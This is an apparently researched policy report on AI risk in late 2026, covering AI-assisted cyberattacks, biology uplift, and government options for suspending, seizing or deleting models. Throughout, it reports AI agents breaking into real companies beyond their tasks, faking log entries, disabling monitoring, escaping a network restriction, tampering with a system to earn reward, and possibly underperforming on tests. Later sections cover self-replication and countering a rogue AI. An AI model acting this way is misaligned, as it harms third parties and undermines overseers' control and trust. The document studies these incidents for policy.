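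More recently, people with fewer skills have become able to carry out attacks. ARTEX is a free program, released in July 2026, that directs several AI agents to probe a network for weaknesses. Its developer says he meant it for authorised security testing. The FBI warned on November 13 that criminals and others had been using it since at least August, and that in some intrusions attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

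Some of the larger reported figures need careful reading. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that, in an attack on customers of a backup service, the attackers tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations. That figure does not count confirmed breaches, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to that many organisations' accounts. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* repeats a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If that is right, the group worked much faster than GTG-1002.

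ARTEX has no built-in model, so users have to connect one. It works with Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, capable enough and showed no visible safeguards against this kind of work. Criminals therefore seem to have done much of the best-documented damage with models well below the frontier. For someone robbing a poorly defended company, a low price and few refusals can matter more than having the most capable model.

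American frontier models were also involved. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents searching for other people's credentials for commercial AI models, and the thieves used the stolen credentials to pay for more searches. A thief using a stolen key looks to the developer like the legitimate customer, at least for a while, which limits what account checks can do.

Serious sabotage still does not require AI. In October 2026 hackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial refrigerators across France. French officials blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and counted 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. One supermarket owner estimated the cost at tens of millions of euros. A second wave in November hit refrigerators at French blood banks. Experts thought the attack had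 been easy because several of the units were obsolete or ran outdated software, and nobody has established that AI played a part. How much a model helped the attackers cannot be judged from the size of the damage. Journalists and officials will be tempted to blame AI for attacks like this one, and they will sometimes be right. Engadget, for example, links an outage lasting days at the UK's benefits department to an "AI-powered hack".

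### Biology and chemistry

Researchers can let a model attempt an entire cyberattack on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. They cannot test help with biological weapons as fully, because a person has to make the weapon by hand in a laboratory, and an experiment that went as far as making one would be unethical. They rely instead on knowledge tests, in which AI systems now outperform people with doctorates, and on trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

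The most informative trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with access to mid-2025 AI models or relying on the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The AI models therefore gave no visible advantage on the main measure.

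The results for the separate tasks are more ambiguous. The researchers pooled them and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with AI modestly reducing a novice's chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. So few people in either group finished the core sequence that the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate.

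The UK government has described AISI's own 2025 work in more striking terms, saying that AI systems were helping non-experts "succeed at lab work that would previously have been out of reach". Both findings can be true, because someone may manage an unfamiliar step with a model's help and still fail to complete a long sequence of steps, any one of which can ruin the result.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn most amateurs into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about December 2026, because frontier models have since advanced by several generations and people have had another year of practice using them. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who might gain more because they can already do the manual work and mainly lack specialist knowledge.

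Biological ability does not appear to have risen as fast as hacking ability. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's published results as a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a small gain on those for the Critical level. He worries that the model may be underperforming on purpose, since OpenAI also reported more signs that it recognises when someone is testing it. He has not confirmed this, and a simpler explanation is that the newer model isn't much better at biology.

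Anthropic divides the danger of its models helping people make chemical or biological weapons into two levels. CB-1 means significantly helping people with a basic technical education produce known weapons. CB-2 means helping people produce new ones, which could be much worse than any in the past. Anthropic has put special safeguards on its strongest models since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave CB-1-level help.

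In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a group with money and scientists could get real help from a model below the company's upper threshold. The warning also applies to Fable 5's weights, because Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, but not to what a customer could get through the filters. Like OpenAI's ratings, these are the company's assessments of its own models.

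There is no well-documented case of an AI model making a biological or chemical attack possible. This is only somewhat reassuring, because such attacks have always been rare. Even if models had doubled the very small yearly chance of an attack, a few years without one would still be likely.

### The alarmed and the sceptical reading

People alarmed by this evidence can point first to how fast the models are improving. In April the best model finished an undefended range three times in ten, and by December two models were finishing a hardened one every time. AISI treats these results as a minimum, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve them. Jailbreaks and stolen keys let some attackers get around the safeguards, and the NCSC expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If criminals can take 67,000 people's data with cheap models,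 it seems complacent to wait and see what they do with better ones. Even a small uplift in biology would be worth worrying about, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

Sceptics reply that attackers keep achieving less than tests predict. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. They also suspect that developers advertise the danger of their models partly to impress investors. On this view, GTG-1002, ARTEX and the other cases are ordinary espionage and theft that AI has sped up.

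The December results weaken the first of these arguments. Zero Energy had sound basic security and no planted weakness, and the models still got through it, though from a starting point they should not have had. Marketing does not explain the results either, because AISI is a government body with nothing to sell. But the sceptics are right that the damage so far is far from mass harm. It consists of stolen data, disrupted services and some successful espionage, all of which are serious crimes.

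Neither side has much evidence on biology. The one large trial is too small and too old to justify confidence that today's models are harmless, and the companies' ratings are judgements about capability that outsiders cannot easily check.

The most useful number for a decision about one deployed model would be the marginal risk of its public version, but hardly anyone has measured this. AISI did not test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Researchers could give some teams the version of Astra that subscribers use, give others a DeepSeek model, and have both attack a network that people are defending. If the teams did about equally well, there would be little case for taking Astra from its users because of cyber misuse, however well it performs with its safeguards off.

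## How dangerous are today's models when they act without authorization?

People directed the attacks that used ARTEX and Anthropic's coding agent. During 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) also broke into real organisations when nobody had told them to. The best-documented cases began in tests or training, usually with some safeguards off. These cases are strong evidence that developers can lose control of their own agents, but weaker evidence about the copies customers use.

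### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software and has to break into it through one particular flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It switched off the classifiers, as is usual in such tests.

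About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

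Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed an automated checker would read the records of their actions and fail them for cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the checker worked. OpenAI was not using such a checker, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. A developer can't assume that agents will leave other companies alone just because attacking them would be pointless.

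The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

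The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset, but they had enough control to change the company's private source code. So the damage was modest, but someone who wanted to do harm could have used the same access to affect the many developers who rely on the platform.

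OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, rather than their budget running out. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

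Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On June 27 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They repaired the system and allowed the tests to resume two days later.

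OpenAI then did to its own research model much of what a seizure order would do. By July 23 it had shut down the work that used this family of models and locked down the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, put the checkpoints in restricted storage, and removed the copies from where researchers had kept them. Yet on July 29 it had to shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had identified only after the first shutdown. Officials with a warrant could easily miss a copy too, since OpenAI missed one on its own machines.

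The inquiry has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They warn that it made errors and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. At least 96 of the records contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but officials basing an order on such records would need to know which ones they could trust.

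### Other break-ins and smaller incidents

Anthropic searched its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar cases within a day. It had meant its Claude models to attack fictional targets, but some mistakenly had internet access and attacked real organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*). They ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, although Anthropic says they still had their safety training.

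A model stole credentials and a database of internal production data from one organisation. In another case, a model stole credentials by distributing malicious software. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* reports that the breaches went back as far as April. Nobody at Anthropic noticed them at the time. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and told the three affected organisations four days later.

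Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving Opus 4.6. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that Anthropic's first search missed the records because the company had relied on an AI agent to look through them.

The Claude models in these cases mistook their targets for part of the test when they began their attacks, whereas many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were going beyond their test. A better description of the test might have prevented some of Anthropic's breaches. It would probably have helped less at OpenAI, which had already told its agents to use only the intended flaw.

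AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, where it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also gives the figure for runs. *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026), which apparently describes the same tests, names the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers were already using both, though Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

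Ten runs in 122 is about one in 12, whereas Anthropic's first search found three breaches in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. But most of Anthropic's agents had no internet connection, so they could not have attacked anyone. The rate among agents with a connection must have been much higher.

Other cases were less serious. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on at least ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. ITPro describes this as closer to spam than hacking, and quotes OpenAI as saying it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

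Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That total is little help in judging danger until someone separates the break-ins from the spam. METR's list is more useful. The Decoder reports that it contained 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

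### The pauses and California's lawsuit

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI soon had to stop work again after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with software tools, until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Querying a chatbot does little harm in itself, but this agent got past the restriction two months after the company began tightening its controls.

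On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated unfair competition law by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that its tests were under control. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

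The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the office also alleges agents gained unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information. If the state proves this, it would be one of the more serious incidents, because it could affect people who have nothing to do with AI. No court has tested any of these claims yet. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

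California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay damages. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. None of these remedies would give the state custody of a model or require OpenAI to delete one. The state is treating the incidents as failures in how OpenAI runs its laboratory, and an injunction on testing would address those failures directly.

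### What the incidents say about customers' copies

A customer's copy of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights as the copies that took part in the July incident, but it runs with classifiers, instructions to stay within bounds, and much smaller budgets for each task. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that customers' agents get, and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also reports that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

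These are preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran on its own safeguards when it badly needed a good result. The outside investigators did not check them, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents could hardly have organised anything on the same scale, but ordinary customers give agents so many tasks that even a very low rate could produce some incidents.

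Customers also create some of the same conditions unintentionally. The behaviour that led to the July attack can be traced partly to a training task in May, in which an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open and tried to break into another system to reach them. Office workers give agents tasks with dead links and missing files every day, and few would expect an agent to respond by attempting a break-in.

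In early October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint. These agents were doing real work rather than being tested, so the report is better evidence about everyday use than anything from ExploitGym, though OpenAI's staff may give agents more access than a customer would. The Canadian company Cohere also said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (The Vanguard USA mentions the case). That case shows a model misbehaving when run by someone other than its developer, but not whether the model chose to do so or its makers had built in the behavior.

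With enough computing power, anyone who stole the weights, or who removed the safeguards from a downloaded model, could deliberately reproduce the conditions of July.

Taking away customers' copies would not have prevented any of the main incidents. Seizing every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol before the July tests, including OpenAI's own, would have removed about one in 20 of the attacking agents. The research model that led the attack had no customers. Anthropic's breaches came from its own test runs, and an order covering only foreigners, like the one against Fable 5, would have let its American staff continue those runs.

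A short halt to the tests on June 27 or July 5 would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have lost only some research time. But to order that halt, a regulator would have needed to know about the alerts and have authority over models still in the laboratory. The AI Kill Switch Act might not grant that authority, because it excludes structured testing.

Hugging Face also needed a capable model to investigate the attack. The safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish its staff from attackers, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. A broad seizure of capable models could have left Hugging Face worse off.

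### Could a model copy itself and resist removal?

The models behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running at OpenAI and sent instructions to the machines they had broken into. The agents therefore did not need to copy their weights elsewhere, and their activity fell sharply when OpenAI's runs ended. If a model had copied its weights to other computers and started running there, stopping the original would not have stopped the copy.

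To replicate itself, a model would have to get hold of its weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep running there without anyone removing it. AISI tests these skills separately, in simulated settings. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI still judged that they were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. In its RepliBench tests (2025), models could rent servers and copy weights protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

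A model can score well on average across separate skills and still be unlikely to complete a task that requires all of them. Consider a hypothetical task with four independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes all four only about 13% of the time. If it instead succeeds 78% of the time on three steps and 5% of the time on the fourth, its average is still about 60%, but it completes the task only about 2% of the time. Officials can therefore learn more from a model's success rate on the hardest step than from its average.

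The July attack makes AISI's judgement somewhat less reassuring. Hundreds of agents shared whatever worked, so once one got past an obstacle, the others could follow. They found working credentials that other people had exposed, got into several companies' systems and ran programs there. On July 19, agents from a later test found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. A copy trying to survive would need all of these skills, and the agents showed them on real networks, not just in a simulation.

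The models did not show that they could steal frontier weights or keep a frontier model running in secret. Weights are large, developers guard them more closely than ordinary research systems, and running one copy of a frontier model may take a few dozen GPUs, whose owner could notice the unauthorized use. A small model could hide much more easily but would be less capable. It therefore seems unlikely that any current model could set up a lasting, independent copy of itself against serious opposition. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and nobody has published a realistic test of the whole sequence, from stealing the weights to keeping a copy running, with the models of late 2026.

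There is also no good evidence that the agents in July were trying to preserve themselves. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents simply waited or reported that the keys no longer worked.

This is only partly reassuring. A model with no goal of surviving might still copy itself to keep a task from failing, just as these agents attacked a company to pass a test.

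### Warning shots or engineering faults?

Many security specialists blame careless engineering. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Gallagher and colleagues that many in his field would call Anthropic's mistake "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company could face lawsuits for it. Bonta likewise dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said that his own agents had achieved similar results without the latest models, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*.

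Plenty of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let them connect through a shared system, and ignored or misread several alerts. It has since extended its monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Others expect the danger to grow as models improve. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one we get. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

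OpenAI's own data give them some support. During one of the research model's training runs, it probed systems outside its task more and more often. Training sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website offered no way to do. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received credit for success. The longer OpenAI let agents work on their tasks in July, the more likely they were to join the message board.

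Both explanations are partly right. Faults in the tests gave the agents their opportunity, but the same faults would have mattered little with a model from 2023, which could not have broken into a well-defended company. Mistakes do more harm as models get better at exploiting them, and no developer can avoid every mistake.

The claim that companies found and contained these failures is harder to defend. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. Anthropic took months to find its breaches and missed one in its first search. If engineering faults are the whole explanation, serious incidents should become rarer as companies fix those faults. The number of reports can't show whether that is happening, because companies are now searching much harder than they were in June. A better test is whether agents cause serious damage again under the new controls. The September escape and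 the October report on disabled monitoring suggest that those controls were not yet reliable.

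## Would acting against the copies remove the danger?

Even OpenAI, which owned its research model and wanted it stopped, overlooked a related checkpoint in July. A government would usually know less and get less help. How much danger an order removes depends on who holds the copies and what people can use instead.

| Who holds the copies | Suspension | Seizure | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Stops the service within hours | Also stops use by staff, if officials get every copy | Works only if nobody has kept or stolen a copy |
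| Cloud companies and licensed customers as well | Works once every holder complies | Needs the help of each country where copies are | Needs proof from every holder |
| Anyone who has downloaded the weights | Stops some hosting services | Takes a few copies and leaves the rest | Deletes a few copies and leaves the rest |
| Machines the model has broken into | Nobody would obey the order | Reaches only machines that officials can find | Works only if officials delete copies faster than the model makes them |

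### When the developer holds every copy

Fable 5's users lost access less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. Suspending a hosted model works well against people who can do harm only through the service. A spy posing as a security tester, a thief with a stolen access key and a customer with a new jailbreak would all lose access at once.

The developer's own staff would still have access to the model unless the order covered them too. That is a serious gap, because the worst incidents of 2026 began inside laboratories. An order to stop running the model for any purpose would close the gap, but it would also stop safety researchers from looking for the fault.

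Suspension also leaves the weights on disks, where someone could steal them. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. If a closed model is about as large, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in under 15 minutes. Developers can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, but heavy compression makes theft easier, according to research Barnett cites. An order could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to delete the weights from idle servers and secure the few copies it keeps.

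Seizure would protect better against insiders, since officials would control the machines or the passwords. But they would rely on the company for a list of the copies, which would not include an employee's secret copy. Destruction has the same weakness, and a worse result if it fails. If someone has already stolen the weights, deleting the developer's copies leaves the thief as the only one with the model.

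### When cloud companies and customers hold copies too

Fable 5 ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service, so a suspension requires several companies to act. This is still manageable because there are few large cloud companies and they have a lot to lose by disobeying an order.

Copies stored in different countries are harder to seize or destroy. Suppose an American cloud company keeps one copy of a model in Virginia and another in Frankfurt. A US court could order the company to delete both, but German prosecutors might want the second copy preserved as evidence. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to hand over data they store abroad when served with a valid warrant, but it does little to resolve a disagreement between two governments over whether to delete that data.

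Customers who run a licensed model on their own machines are the hardest holders to supervise. A developer can encrypt the weights and supply the key only to approved hardware, and can then stop the model by withholding the key. Without this encryption, the state has to trust each customer or inspect its machines.

The shutdown procedures that California wants developers to prepare with their cloud providers would be most useful here. Wiblin reports that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, including outsiders gaining access to the controls. A switch that works across every cloud would attract hackers, since taking it over would let them cut off all the model's users at once.

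### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can detect missing uranium partly by comparing how much a country has with how much it should have. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so a complete set of weights in the developer's vault is no evidence that there isn't another set elsewhere.

Verifiable deletion is "an unsolved problem", according to Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation best known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Ordinary training leaves many copies behind. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process might not record a theft, because an attacker can sometimes work out the weights from a chip's physical side effects, such as its power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the chips.

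The problem is worst between rival states. If the United States deleted a dangerous model and truthfully told China so, China would have no way to confirm it. Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should lead to monitoring of what the developer runs and surveillance for leaks, even if the model is later deleted. He adds that this might still fail, because someone could have taken the weights before the surveillance began.

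Detecting a hidden copy is much harder than detecting a new training run, because a finished model can run on so few chips. Officials could look for training runs in large data centres, but they would have to monitor small clusters as well to rule out a hidden copy. Barnett concludes that preventing dangerous models from being trained would cost far less than containing them afterwards.

His plan would ban training above a set amount of computing power and gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect one another. That is a far larger intervention than seizing one company's model, and it would need the agreement of the United States and China.

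Prevention might also work only for a limited time. Estimates Barnett cites suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After three years, a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take about 3,700 at the slower rate and less than one at the faster rate. With estimates that far apart, nobody can say how long a limit on training would hold, which is why he wants to restrict research too.

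Barnett's paper is a better argument for controlling the next generation of models than for seizing the current one. His plan would let people keep using existing models because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous, though he thinks companies could soon build models that are.

The verification problem matters more for some dangers than for others. If the worry is thousands of petty criminals using a model for fraud, deleting nearly all the copies would prevent most of the harm, and a sworn statement from the developer might be good enough. If a single copy could cause a catastrophe, one surviving copy would leave that danger in place. The case for deletion seems strongest for such models, but the state could be least sure that deleting them had removed the danger.

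### When anyone can download the weights

Officials have the most leverage over an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the full weights by July 27. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published on July 23. An order that week might still have kept the weights private, but Moonshot is a Chinese company, so only China could have enforced one.

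After a model is published, a government can make it harder to get by telling sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files and cloud companies to stop offering it. This would affect many people, because many users of large open models never download them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far too much for an ordinary computer. But a capable criminal group or foreign intelligence service that already had a copy could still rent or buy suitable machines to run it.

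California's plan does not solve this problem, and according to Al Bayan, the state's own report concedes that it doesn't. The governor's office describes protocols for companies to "shut down their models", which assumes the companies still control them.

In 2026, Americans debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Supporters of restrictions can cite the FBI's finding that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, and Cohere's claim that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to Beijing.

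Restrictions would do much more about dangers hidden in a model than about criminals who use one. A bank that stops using Qwen is safe from anything hidden in Qwen, no matter how many copies other people have. But a ban on DeepSeek would do little to stop a criminal abroad from using it to break into the bank's systems, because he would ignore the ban.

The restrictions also vary in how easy they are to enforce. The federal government can refuse to use Chinese models itself, as any customer can. A ban on American cloud companies hosting them would be harder to defend but fairly easy to check. A ban on possessing the files would require officials to search private computers, and it would face the constitutional limits Thorlin describes on regulating open weights.

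Opponents' best argument is that restrictions would mainly burden people who obey them. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July attack when commercial models would not help, and the legal AI company Harvey built a product on Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to countries that fear losing access to American ones, as Britain did in June, but warn that this fallback is more politically exposed than people tend to assume. A US ban would pressure allies to follow, and some would lose the alternative they adopted because of an earlier US order.

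### When a model spreads by itself

No current model is likely to set up lasting copies of itself against serious opposition. If a future model did, governments would have nobody to give an order to, and would have to attack the machines running the copies or the networks connecting those machines.

Vermeer (2025) wrote *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* for RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government. He examined what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considered only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could take quickly without waiting for other countries.

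The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

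It is very uncertain whether this would work. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulses might do more damage to power lines, which would cut off the AI's electricity but also leave the people fighting it without power. Other nuclear states would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

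Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but hospitals, banks, traffic control and the armed forces all rely on it. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators constantly tell other networks which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew those announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
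- **The address directory.** The domain name system turns names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other machines keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** The world has over 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private networks and satellites would still carry some.

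Any of these would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. One kind of program would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find copies and delete them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. But they are still speculative, and a hunter might need a lot of independence to succeed, which could make it another system that nobody controlled.

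Vermeer's study excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he expects them to be an important part of any response. It therefore doesn't show that an escaped model would be unstoppable. In the first hours or days, finding the machines that run the model and switching them off could be enough. The drastic options become relevant only if that fails, so governments and cloud companies have good reason to agree in advance who may shut the machines down, and on what evidence.

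### What people would use instead

Even if officials removed every copy, attackers would move to the next best tool, so the danger would fall only by the model's marginal risk.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives some idea of how good the model was at hacking in July 2026. It scored 32% on the hacking test ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

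The gap was much larger on the hardest work. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models did so in about 20. Removing the best closed models that month would therefore have left attackers with a clearly weaker tool, at least for breaking into well-built software.

But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary criminals would have had to get past. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without a good jailbreak, the weaker open model might have been more useful, in which case removing a closed model would not have reduced what that person could do.

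Pushing attackers towards open models would also make them harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign because the spies were using its service, where it could watch what they did and close their accounts. If they had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer could have noticed.

The substitutes are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months overall, and AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months for hacking. Kimi K3 roughly fits that range. It averaged 17 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, managed 16 on an AISI network of the same length. The comparison is only rough if the testers gave the two models different budgets.

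These lags limit how long a suspension can delay access to an ability. Each lag begins when a closed model first reaches the ability, which may be well before officials act. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. If open models take four to seven months to match its hacking ability, they will do so between early January and early April 2027. An order against Astra in early December would therefore delay access by one to four months.

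That estimate could be too low. A lag measured across many tasks may understate how long the rarest and most dangerous skills take to spread, as Kimi K3's failure on the hardest outcome suggests. Developers also sometimes train models on the answers of stronger ones, so taking a leading model offline might slow the developers who copy it. But rival closed models have no such lag. A customer who lost Astra could switch to a competitor the same day, so to get the full delay, a government would have to suspend every model of similar ability.

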